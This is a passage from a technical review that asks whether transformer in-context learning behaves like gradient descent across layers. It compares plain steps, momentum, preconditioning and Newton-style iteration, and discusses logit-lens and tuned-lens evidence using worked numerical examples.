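Mazzawi and colleagues call the translation and capital-city results "highly comparable" to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals, where the loss was 31 points. The dictionary results also got much worse when the questions were worded differently from those used to compute the weight change. A fixed weight change can replace some prompts almost completely but others only in part.

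Even the successes do not support the strong claim. As in Mishra and colleagues' imitation training, Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the weights to the prompted model's own activations, not to correct answers. They also removed an instruction or a list of facts from the prompt, and an instruction such as "add these numbers" contains no worked examples on which a model could compute an error.

### From one block to a whole model

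The argument extends to a stack of blocks by induction. The weight change in block 1 makes its output for the query without the demonstrations equal its output with them. Block 2 then receives the same query vector as in the prompted model, so the same calculation gives its weight change, and likewise for each later block. In block 2, $a$ is what the attention part would produce if the demonstrations were removed after block 1, rather than the zero-shot value, so the second weight change covers only what block 2 itself takes from the demonstrations.

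Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the prompt differed by about one millionth from the outputs with the weight change in place of the prompt. Innocenti and Achour extended the formula to every token in the prompt and to blocks that normalize their inputs in the usual way.

Models such as Gemma and Llama need a different version because they have no biases to absorb the shift in the residual stream. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* makes rank-one changes to two feed-forward matrices and puts the remaining shift into a vector that scales the feed-forward output. The change in each entry of that vector is the shift divided by the corresponding feed-forward output. The method fails if that output is zero, and it is numerically unstable at the low precision that large models often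 use.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each new token, they computed fresh weight changes for all layers and removed the prompt and everything written so far. They then compared the modified model's predictions with those of the original model, which still had the full text. The logits, the scores that determine each token's probability, matched almost perfectly, and both models chose the same tokens. Tests with images as context and with another pretrained model, Falcon, gave the same result.

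This confirms the algebra on real language models. But the identity held even though the Mars prompt has no correct answer and contains no demonstrations, so there was no loss on demonstrations that could have fallen.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* also points out that infinitely many sets of weight changes would give the same outputs, and that changing the last layer alone could in theory reproduce the prompt's whole effect. Its method spreads the change over all layers partly because this keeps the change in each layer small. The same forward pass of a 24-layer model can therefore be described as 24 weight changes or as one, so we cannot count steps of gradient descent by counting these changes.

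Innocenti and Achour looked for a relation between the weight changes in different blocks. They trained a five-block transformer on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs and 50 demonstrations per prompt, and computed the cosine similarity between the blocks' weight changes for the query. If the blocks were taking small successive steps on one problem, we might expect these changes to point in similar directions. They found no consistent pattern in the similarities at any stage of training.

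This seems to favour separate problems, but the comparison is inconclusive because the hidden units in a block's feed-forward part have no fixed order. Shuffling them, along with the weights that read from them, leaves the block's output unchanged but changes the cosine with every other block. Comparing what each block adds to the residual stream would be more informative, since all the blocks share it.

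### Steps that run along the prompt

Dherin and colleagues also make a case for reading their weight changes as gradient descent, with one step per prompt token. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the tokens of the prompt and $W_i$ the weights that reproduce the effect of the first $i$ of them. Adding the next token changes the weights by

$$W_{i+1}-W_i=\frac{W_0\,\big(A(c_1,\dots,c_{i+1},x)-A(c_1,\dots,c_i,x)\big)\,a^T}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

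where $A$ is the attention output for the query $x$. This is a gradient step with learning rate $h=1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ on a loss that is linear in the weights and different for each token. A token that does not affect the attention output produces no step.

They concede that the gradient form is automatic. For any matrix $G$, the loss $-\text{trace}(G^TW)/h$ has the gradient $-G/h$, so one step of size $h$ adds $G$ to $W$. Such a loss has no minimum and involves no correct answer. In the two-dimensional example, if a token changes the shift from (0, 1) to (0, −3), that change is a descent step on one such loss. If a token changes it to (0, 1.5) instead, that change is a descent step on another.

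Dherin and colleagues have a better argument for a special case. With linear attention and suitable weights, similar to those in Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, the token for demonstration $i$ contributes $-\eta(\omega_0x_i-y_i)x_i$, where $\omega_0$ is the starting weight of a small linear model. This is a true gradient step on a squared error, but every token's error is computed at $\omega_0$. For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), with $\omega_0=0$ and $\eta=0.1$, the contributions are 0.2 and 0.8, and the weight ends at 1. If the second token had used the weight left by the first, it would have contributed 0.72 and the weight would have ended at 0.92. The tokens together therefore make up one full-batch step, as Dherin and colleagues conclude, rather than successive steps.

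They also ran an experiment that could have contradicted their account. They gave a transformer trained on linear regression one demonstration at a time and compared the implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights on the same demonstrations. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two weight changes remained closely aligned. The falling loss is weak evidence, since any model that learns regression from its prompt would show it. The alignment is more interesting, but it comes from a model trained for this one task. In the GPT model that Deutch and colleagues examined, the effects of prompting and fine-tuning were much less similar.

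In another test, the steps shrank smoothly towards zero as the prompt grew, but they stayed erratic when a recurrent network replaced the attention layer. Dherin and colleagues take this as a sign of stable learning. A simpler explanation is that softmax attention computes a weighted average, and adding one more item to an average of 50 usually changes it very little. The steps would probably shrink even for prompts with nothing to learn from.

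These steps run from left to right along the prompt, not up through the layers. A 24-layer model with a 100-token prompt has 24 separate sequences of 100 steps, one per layer. Each sequence starts from its own layer's trained weights rather than from where the layer below stopped. Even if every sequence were gradient descent, adding layers would add more sequences without making any of them longer.

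### A new problem in every layer

A theorem by Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, does deal with steps up the layers, and it keeps the softmax. It relies on the fact that the exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product in a larger space, so there is a function $\phi$ for which $e^{k^Tq}=\phi(k)^T\phi(q)$. If the demonstration tokens have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the attention output for a query vector $q$ is

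$$\Big(W_0+\frac{1}{D}\sum_i v_i\otimes\phi(k_i)\Big)\phi(q)$$

Here $D$ is the softmax denominator, and $W_0$ collects the contribution of the query's own tokens. This is the output of a different model, $f(z)=W\phi(z)$, after one gradient step from $W_0$ on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i^T\,W\phi(k_i)$$

Ren and Liu call $f$ the dual model of the attention layer. Its training inputs are the keys, its labels are the values, and its test input is the query vector.

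The equivalence is exact for any attention weights, but the loss is unusual. It is lower when predictions point in the same direction as the values, and it is linear in $W$, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A second step would repeat the first, and Ren and Liu note that $W$ can grow without limit. The layer's value matrix produces the labels, which may be unrelated to "Positive" or "Negative". Since $D$ and $W_0$ depend on the query, each query also has its own loss and starting point.

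For $L$ attention layers, the theorem gives a sequence of $L$ dual models, each of which takes one step:

1. The model for layer $l$ starts from its own initial weights. Its training data are the keys and values that layer $l$ computes from the demonstration vectors of the layer below.
2. It takes one gradient step on its own loss.
3. The trained model's prediction is the query's new vector. The difference between its predictions before and after training, suitably rescaled, gives the new demonstration vectors.
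4. These vectors supply the data for the model in layer $l+1$, which starts again from different weights.

So for arbitrary attention weights, the theorem describes $L$ one-step problems. Only data passes from one problem to the next, and no model receives a second gradient descent step.

The theorem leaves out feed-forward parts, normalization and residual connections, and it lets demonstrations attend to later ones. The missing residual connections are a serious gap here, because successive corrections can add up only if each layer's output is added to a running sum. Ren and Liu's main experiment uses a single layer trained on regression, with 1,200 random features to approximate $\phi$. The layer and its dual model gave the same output, which checks only the algebra.

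Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*, reach a similar conclusion for attention without the softmax. They argue that one such layer, whatever its weights, is equivalent to one gradient step on a specific dataset, and they extend this to models that read text from left to right. They find that prompting a model with several layers resembles greedy layer-wise training. This old method for deep networks trains the first layer on its own objective, fixes it, then trains the second layer on the first layer's outputs, and so on.

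Like LCGD, greedy training satisfies layer causality. But each layer has its own objective, and because the equivalence to greedy training holds for all weights, it cannot guarantee that these objectives contribute to a common goal. Even untrained layers, which learn nothing useful from a prompt, would be equivalent to greedy training on some dataset.

### Descent on the predictions themselves

Separate one-step problems do become one descent if each layer fits the part of the answers that the layers below have not yet fitted. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, describe such a process. In functional gradient descent, a step changes a function's predictions directly, without reference to any weights. For squared error, the step from $f_k$ to $f_{k+1}$ is

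$$f_{k+1}(x)=f_k(x)+\eta\sum_i\big(y_i-f_k(x_i)\big)\,\kappa(x_i,x)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how similar two inputs are. Each demonstration's remaining error moves the predictions for all inputs that resemble it. An attention layer can carry out this step if its scores supply $\kappa$ and its values supply the remaining errors. With the plain dot product as $\kappa$, the result is gradient descent on a linear model, as in Proposition 1. Other similarity measures allow the layers to fit curves.

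For example, suppose two demonstrations have the answers 2 and 4. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the other and 0.8 to the query. The learning rate is 0.5 and all predictions start at 0.

| After layer | Error left on first demonstration | Error left on second demonstration | Prediction for the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −0.375 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
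| 3 | −0.375 | 0.47 | 3.15 |

With more layers, the prediction approaches 3.2. The layers carry out successive steps of one gradient descent, because they all reduce the same squared error and each starts from the previous layer's result.

Cheng and colleagues show that a simple setting of the weights makes a transformer with non-linear attention carry out this procedure. If the form of the attention matches the process that generated the data, the predictions converge to the best possible given the demonstrations. They also give theoretical and experimental evidence that transformers learn this procedure in training. Their results concern learning non-linear functions from prompts, which is far from predicting ordinary text. A language model uses softmax attention for every task, so its attention may not match the process that generated the data well.

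Different layers can measure similarity differently. If layer 2 uses a different $\kappa$ from layer 1, a small enough step still cannot increase the squared error on the demonstrations, provided the new $\kappa$ is a valid kernel, meaning it behaves like a dot product in some space. A pretrained model with different weights in every layer could therefore take successive steps of descent on the same squared error, as long as each layer works from the errors left by the layers before it.

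## Telling plain steps from momentum and curvature correction

If a model's layers take successive steps to reduce the same squared error, those steps could follow plain gradient descent or a faster method, such as momentum or curvature correction. These methods differ in what each layer must leave in the residual stream for the next. They also need different numbers of layers, which can be roughly compared with the depth of real models.

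### Four update rules

For a small linear model with weights $w$ and $N$ demonstrations, let

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_ix_i^T,\qquad b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i$$

The gradient of the squared error is then $Sw-b$. The eigenvalues of $S$ measure how much the inputs vary in different directions, and so how sharply the loss curves in each. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If one feature of the inputs varies a lot and another very little, $\kappa$ is large, and a learning rate small enough to keep gradient descent stable on the first feature makes progress slow on the second.

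| Method | Update | What each demonstration's token must hold besides its input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | $w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta(Sw_k-b)$ | The part of its answer not yet fitted |
| Heavy-ball momentum | $w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta(Sw_k-b)+\beta(w_k-w_{k-1})$ | The same, and the last change to it |
| Preconditioned descent | $w_{k+1}=w_k-A(Sw_k-b)$ | The part not yet fitted, if $A$ is fixed in the layer's weights |
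| Newton's method with an iterated inverse | $M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$, with $w_k=M_kb$ | Its full answer, and the product $M_kx_j$ |

Newton's method computes the best weights, $S^{-1}b$, directly, which requires inverting $S$. The iterated version approximates the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. If $S$ is the single number 0.5 and the first guess is 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, which approach the true inverse, 2. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039.

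The matrix $M_k$ looks too large for a token vector, but no token has to hold all of it. If each token holds $x_j$ and $M_kx_j$, the next product is

$$M_{k+1}x_j=2M_kx_j-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i M_kx_i\,\big(x_i^TM_kx_j\big)$$

The sum is linear attention, with $M_kx_j$ as the query, the inputs as keys and the products $M_kx_i$ as values. The layers' weights can absorb the factor of 2, so one layer performs one iteration. A final layer then combines the products with the answers. The answers stay unchanged until that layer, whereas in Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues every layer subtracts part of them.

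### Why a running sum is not momentum

The residual stream adds up the outputs of all layers, but this alone doesn't show momentum, because plain gradient descent also adds up its steps. A method with momentum must also keep its previous step and reuse part of it in the next one. The table continues the one-weight example from the background section (best weight 3, learning rate 0.1) and compares plain descent with momentum at $\beta=0.5$.

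| Step | Plain: size of step | Plain: weight | Momentum: size of step | Momentum: weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 2.352 | 0.852 | 3.372 |

The third momentum step takes the weight past 3 because 0.66 of its 0.852 comes from the previous step. A layer could not compute this third step from the running total alone, since many different pairs of steps add up to 2.52. The model would also need to store the previous step in separate directions of the residual stream.

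Researchers could therefore test for momentum directly by editing the stored step while leaving the unfitted part of each answer unchanged. The next layer's correction would change if the model uses momentum, but not if it uses plain descent.

### How many layers each method needs

With the best fixed learning rate, a plain step multiplies the error in the slowest direction by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. Momentum with its best settings eventually multiplies it by $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$ per step. At a condition number $\kappa$ of 100, these factors are 0.980 and 0.818. If the iterated inverse starts from a well-chosen multiple of the identity matrix, its error begins at the same 0.980 and squares with every iteration. The table shows how many steps each method needs to cut the error to a thousandth of its starting value.

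| Condition number | Plain steps | Steps with momentum | Iterations of the inverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35 | 11 | 6 |
| 100 | 346 | 35 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 110 | 12 |

The step counts in the last two columns are low estimates. Momentum has no previous step to use at the start, so at a condition number of 100 it can need up to 58 steps. The count for the iterated inverse depends on its first guess. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a multiple of $S$ itself, which would take about 16 iterations instead of 9.

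An iteration may also take more than one layer. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform one iteration per layer, plus a fixed number of layers before and after, and cite an earlier construction that needed 13 layers per iteration. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two layers of linear attention per iteration. Nine iterations could therefore take from about 9 to 117 layers.

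GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a 350-million-parameter GPT model that Dai and colleagues trained has 24. At a condition number of 100, 24 plain steps would leave 62% of the error in the slowest direction, and 96 would leave 15%. Cutting the error to a thousandth would require a condition number of at most about 7 with 24 layers and about 28 with 96.

This does not rule out plain steps in language models. Choosing between "Positive" and "Negative" requires only that the right answer get the higher probability, and a few steps may be enough for that if most of the useful information lies in the steep directions. Stopping early can even be better when the demonstrations are noisy. But plain descent with one fixed learning rate cannot explain a model that fits a badly conditioned regression almost exactly in 24 layers.

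Fast progress is not evidence of momentum either. Each layer has its own weights, so it can have its own learning rate, and varying the rate can speed up plain gradient descent. Suppose the eigenvalues lie between 0.1 and 1. Two plain steps at the best single rate, 1.82, leave 67% of the error in the worst direction, while one step at 1.15 and one at 4.31 leave only 50%. At a condition number of 100, a well-chosen sequence of rates cuts the error to a thousandth in 38 steps, which nearly matches momentum's eventual convergence rate without storing a previous step. Pretraining would have to fit these rates to the typical range of eigenvalues.

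### How trained layers correct curvature

Researchers have trained transformers on regression to see which of these methods they learn. The trained models compared in this section, including those of von Oswald and colleagues, started from random weights and were trained only on regression, not on ordinary text.

One model of von Oswald and colleagues applied the same linear attention layer twice. Early in training it resembled two steps of plain gradient descent, but it went on to do better. A variant they call GD++ described the final model almost perfectly. In GD++, each layer corrects the answers as before and also transforms every input, including the query's:

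$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^T)\,x_j$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs, so $XX^T$ is $N$ times $S$. The transformation needs no extra attention head, because the value matrix also passes on the inputs and the output projection writes them back multiplied by $-\gamma$.

In a direction where $XX^T$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the inputs shrink by the factor $1-\gamma\lambda$. Eigenvalues depend on the square of the inputs, so the new eigenvalue is

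$$\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2=\lambda-2\gamma\lambda^2+\gamma^2\lambda^3$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.25 and an eigenvalue of 0.1 becomes 0.090. The steep direction is then 2.8 times as steep as the shallow one, instead of 10 times. The next step can use a higher learning rate, and with the best rate it leaves 47% of the error instead of 82%. The transformation also applies to the query's input, so the relation between inputs and answers is still linear.

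A direction with an eigenvalue of exactly $1/\gamma$ shrinks to zero, so any error left there can no longer be corrected. Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ from their trained models and found that the eigenvalues stayed below $1/\gamma$. For prompts with 25 demonstrations, $\gamma$ was 0.099, which puts $1/\gamma$ at about 10, and the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.712 over 10,000 tasks. By the formula, one transformation reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to at most 16.

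The learned $\gamma$ also fell from 0.179 for prompts with 10 demonstrations to 0.029 for those with 100. $XX^T$ is a sum over the demonstrations, so its eigenvalues are larger for longer prompts, and the correction was therefore fitted to one prompt length.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a model with five layers that had separate weights. It beat five steps of plain descent and matched GD++ when each layer had its own learning rate and $\gamma$. It also beat a model that applied one layer ten times, so separate weights helped more here than doubling the depth.

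The evidence for GD++ is weaker in the five-layer model than in the looped one. For the looped model, von Oswald and colleagues could average the trained weights with those of GD++ without losing performance. With five separate layers, this usually failed. The evidence there is that GD++ and the trained model make similar predictions, but GD++ had ten adjustable constants for achieving that match.

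### When one layer can do the work of many

A layer can also correct curvature without transforming the inputs, by storing a preconditioning matrix in its weights. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best such matrix for one layer of linear attention. They assumed that all prompts draw their inputs from the same normal distribution. If its covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and the prompt has $n$ demonstrations, the layer should scale the gradient in direction $i$ by

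$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 and ten demonstrations, the factors are 0.83 and 4.5, so one step removes on average 83% of the error in the steep direction and 45% in the shallow one. With 1,000 demonstrations, the factors are about 1.0 and 9.9, and one step removes about 99% in both. The second term in the denominator makes the factors smaller when there are few demonstrations and their covariance is a poor estimate of the true one.

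A second layer would improve the prediction on the long prompt by almost nothing. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, reach the same conclusion for deep linear attention models when the covariance is the same in every prompt. Depth then helps only if the prompt is short. It helps even on infinitely long prompts if the covariance is rotated at random from one prompt to the next.

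If the next prompt in the example swaps the steep and shallow directions, the factor of 9.9 applies to the eigenvalue of 1. The step then overshoots and leaves an error almost nine times as large, with the opposite sign. Since no fixed matrix suits both prompts, the model has to adapt to each prompt's covariance in the forward pass, either by taking several smaller steps or by transforming the inputs.

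Language models are probably closer to this second case, because prompts about film reviews and prompts about financial news are likely to vary along different features. So repeated steps would be useful to a pretrained model, but this does not show that pretraining produces them.

Ahn and colleagues also studied deeper models and found that, for two layers with restricted weights and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the best solution is two gradient steps with a separate learning rate for each coordinate. For any number of layers, they found weights at which the training loss has zero gradient and the model carries out preconditioned descent or GD++. A zero gradient does not guarantee that these weights are the best or that training will reach them, but three-layer models did learn weights of this form, and their loss was close to zero.

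### Comparing layers with Newton's method

Fu and colleagues tested a model much closer to a language model. It has the GPT-2 architecture, with softmax attention, feed-forward parts and a causal mask, but they trained it only on regression. They fitted a separate readout to each layer to get its prediction for the query, then compared the errors of these predictions with those of plain gradient descent and the iterated inverse after different numbers of steps.

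The transformer's predictions improved from layer to layer at the same rate as those of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching about three iterations. Plain gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match this progress, and some single layers improved the predictions as much as hundreds of its steps. Badly conditioned inputs slowed gradient descent but had little effect on the transformer. The last layers improved more slowly, perhaps because so little error was left.

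If the iterated inverse starts from the learning rate times the identity matrix, $k$ iterations give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ plain gradient descent steps from zero. Six iterations equal 64 steps and nine equal 512, so a layer that advances from the sixth iteration to the ninth makes as much progress as 448 plain steps. Because both methods can reach the same weights, we can't tell from a model's final prediction which one produced it, and the number of layers it took is better evidence.

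Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Using different rates in different layers would not close the gap between the two. At a condition number of 100, it reduces the number of gradient descent steps from 346 to 38, while the nine iterations that compute the inverse would take only three layers at three iterations per layer.

GD++ might close the gap. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that with suitable settings GD++ converges as fast as Newton's method. The eigenvalue formula shows roughly how. If the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=4/3$, the transformation leaves none larger than 1/9 and hardly changes those near zero, so the condition number can fall by a factor of almost nine. One Newton iteration only halves the corresponding ratio, so three iterations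 reduce it by a factor of eight.

One layer of GD++ could thus keep pace with about three iterations when the problem is badly conditioned. This $\gamma$ eliminates the direction with eigenvalue 0.75, but the same layer can completely fit the error in that direction before that matters. This arithmetic shows only that the speed Fu and colleagues measured does not require an explicit matrix inverse. It is not evidence that their model's layers transform inputs in this way.

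Plain gradient descent at one step per layer is therefore too slow to describe these models. It is less clear whether to call the alternative Newton's method or gradient descent with curvature correction. Because the readouts are separate, they also don't show whether later layers use the predictions that Fu and colleagues extracted from earlier ones.

### Models with something like momentum

Vladymyrov and colleagues found a closer relative of momentum in transformers with linear attention. They trained these models on noisy regression problems in which some prompts had much noisier answers than others. They also proved that each layer of such a model maintains the weights $w$ of a linear regression, together with a second vector $u$. If the attention matrices are diagonal, the updates have the form

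$$u_{l+1}=(I-\Lambda_l)u_l+\Gamma_l g_l,\qquad w_{l+1}=(1+s_l)w_l-\Pi_l g_l-\Phi_l u_l$$

where $g_l$ is proportional to the gradient of the regression loss. The vector $u$ accumulates past gradients, and the next layer adds some of it to the weights, which is how momentum works. It differs from the heavy-ball rule in that the gradient also changes $w$ directly, and the coefficients can depend on the layer and the prompt.

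The model stores $u$ in the demonstrations' inputs. A layer can multiply the gradient direction by a demonstration's remaining answer and add the result to that demonstration's input. Later layers then use it when they compare inputs. GD++ is the special case in which $u$ stays at zero, so a linear transformer can have this second vector without using it. Vladymyrov and colleagues identify a momentum-like term in the algorithm their models learned, and these models did better than GD++ when the noise level varied.

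Some of this advantage probably came from a different operation, in which a layer can shrink all the answers in a prompt by an amount that depends on their total squared size. Noisy answers tend to be larger, so the layer shrinks them more. With 20 demonstrations, the best estimate is about 80% of the ordinary least-squares solution when the noise variance is 5, but 50% when it is 20. This adjustment improves the prediction without a gradient step or momentum.

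### Layers that prepare the data or choose what to measure

Some layers may have to prepare the data before any steps can begin. In von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer model, for example, the first layer joined inputs and answers from separate tokens. In their construction for this layer, each token includes a vector for its position. The query vector of an input's token matches the key of the next position, so the softmax puts nearly all the attention weight there. The layer then copies the answer from that position into the input's token.

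A text-generating model would have to copy in the other direction, from the input to the answer's token, because its mask stops an input from attending to the answer after it. When the input is a whole sentence, as in a film review, one copying layer is unlikely to be enough. If a 24-layer model used six layers for copying, it would have at most 18 left for optimization steps.

In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) found a similar division in models trained on regression with 16 input features, of which at most four affected the answer. When they switched off one attention head at a time, they found that all the heads in the first layer mattered, while in each later layer one head mattered much more than the rest. After they removed the less important heads from the later layers and briefly retrained the model, it performed almost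 as well as before at every layer.

They suggest that the first layer gives more weight to features that correlate with the answers, and that later layers run gradient descent on the result. The correlation between features and answers is also the first gradient step from zero weights, so the first layer may compute the same quantity as that step but use it to rescale the inputs. The experiment supports the claim that the first layer works differently from the rest, but it is weaker evidence that the later layers perform gradient descent, because one head can perform many other simple operations.

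Depth can also help when the layers aren't descending an error. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares deep and shallow transformers that can pass the same total number of values between tokens. In the paper's theory, each layer takes a measurement of the unknown regression weights, and a deep model can use the result of one measurement to choose the next.

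This freedom does not help if the possible weights follow a normal distribution, because the best set of measurements does not depend on the results. It helps if the possible weights form a tree. For example, a tree with eight levels has 256 possible answers and 255 branching points. A deep model can follow the path with eight measurements because each result determines which branching point it measures next, whereas a single layer has to choose all eight in advance.

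Trained models behaved as predicted. Deep and shallow models did equally well on the normal distribution. On the tree, the deep models beat the best strategy that Raj and Reddy could find without such choices, but did worse than the theory's step-by-step strategy.

Raj and Reddy also took the settings that determine what the later layers measure and replaced them with those from another prompt. The error rose sharply if the two prompts' paths separated early in the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. It changed little if the paths were close or the replacement began late. The later layers therefore depended on what earlier layers had found, as they would in gradient descent. But here the earlier layers determined what to measure next, and no layer had to correct an error left by another.

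### Momentum between tokens

Dai and colleagues offer momentum as support for their account of language models. They added a term to the attention formula that averages the values of earlier tokens, with less weight on older ones:

$$\text{MoAttn}(q_t)=\text{Attn}(q_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\beta^{\,t-i}v_i$$

They trained an ordinary 350M model and one with this change, both with 24 layers and on ordinary text. On validation texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 15.14 to 15.02, a drop of about 0.008 in the average loss per token. On six datasets with demonstrations in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. The largest gain was on IMDB film reviews, from 64.0% to 70.3%, and the smallest was on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, from 68.7% to 69.0%.

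The accuracy gain is large enough to be interesting, but it comes from one training run of each kind, so some of it could be chance. Dai and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation. The extra term makes attention favour recent tokens, which earlier work had found helps language models.

The extra term does not closely match momentum even between tokens. If each token's value were a gradient and momentum carried it forward, the oldest tokens would count most, because every later step would reuse them. With $\beta=0.5$ and three tokens, the total weights would be 1.75, 1.5 and 1 from oldest to newest. The extra term instead has weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the newest token counts most. It also does not depend on the keys, so it adds the same vector whatever the current token's query vector is.

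The average runs over earlier tokens within one layer, so layer 10's average does not include the correction that layer 9 made. The experiment therefore cannot show whether successive layers act like successive steps of gradient descent, with or without momentum.

An architecture that carried the previous layer's step into the next would be a closer analogy to momentum. If it performed better than an ordinary transformer, that would show that the added connection is useful, and perhaps that ordinary layers had not already learned to do the same thing, but it would not show that ordinary transformers use momentum.

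## Reading the prediction after every layer

If a pretrained model's layers take gradient steps in the way von Oswald and colleagues describe, the same read-out should recover the running answer to the query after any layer, because that answer stays in one part of the residual stream. The error on the demonstrations should fall steadily with depth. The query should also keep drawing on the demonstrations in most layers, because every step uses the errors stored there. Newton's method with an iterated inverse, by contrast, has no running answer to read before the last layer.

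### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest read-out is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Like the layer-by-layer predictions in LCGD, it skips the layers above layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix $W_U$ to the vector $h_\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

On GPT-2, these guesses approach the final answer fairly steadily with depth. The method is much less reliable on other models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no sensible next words before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess was often the token the model had last read.

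There are two likely causes. The skipped layers may add a vector that isn't zero on average, and different layers may store the same information along different directions. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both by giving each layer its own matrix and offset:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, without changing the model. With this lens, perplexity falls from layer to layer in models with up to 20 billion parameters. The lens also seems to read information that the model uses. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the more removing a direction affected the lens's output, the more it tended to affect the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

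To test whether one read-out works at every layer, Belrose and colleagues applied the lens trained for one layer to other layers. In Pythia 12B, this raised the next-token loss only modestly when the layers were close together. The loss rose more between layers whose vectors vary along different directions, and these tend to be far apart. The prediction therefore keeps roughly the same form over a few layers but not over the whole model. Plain gradient descent would not cause this drift, because later layers would only add to the running sum, not move it. The small increase in loss between neighbouring layers is weak evidence for descent, since the residual stream carries most of its contents past any single layer unchanged.

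### What a falling curve can show

Perplexity that falls with depth is consistent with gradient descent, but also with a model that builds features in stages. For example, an image classifier might detect edges in its early layers, eyes in its middle layers and faces in its last ones. A prediction based on the eyes would be correct more often than one based only on edges, even though no layer had corrected an earlier prediction.

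Even a single read-out that works at every layer would not settle whether the layers perform gradient descent. For example, a four-layer network could add up four independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Layer 1 outputs the first number, and each later layer adds the next. The running total is always the best estimate of the final sum, and its mean squared error falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Yet no layer uses the error left by earlier layers. If we skip layer 2, the final answer is off by the entire second number, whereas in gradient descent the later steps would partly make up for the skipped one.

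A more specific test comes from work on residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its output to a running vector, as transformer layers do. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, start from a first-order approximation. If a block adds a small output $F(h)$ to the vector $h$, the loss changes by about

$$F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

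Training lowers the loss, so it should push each block to move $h$ against the gradient. In four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was consistently negative, especially in the later blocks. In two of the networks, the first blocks changed $h$ by up to twice its own length, far more than later blocks did, and removing the first blocks ruined the predictions. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks mostly build features and later blocks mostly refine them.

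Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens of ordinary text. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. This alignment is still far stronger than chance, because only 5% of random pairs of vectors with the same number of dimensions had a cosine below −0.0006.

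The pattern therefore also appears in transformers, but it provides little evidence about in-context learning. The gradient in this test depends on the next token, which the model has not yet seen, so no layer can be computing it. A negative cosine means only that a layer's output tends to lower the loss on average, as training would ensure. The network that adds four numbers passes the same test, since the product of a layer's output and the gradient averages −1 in every layer when the loss is half the squared error.

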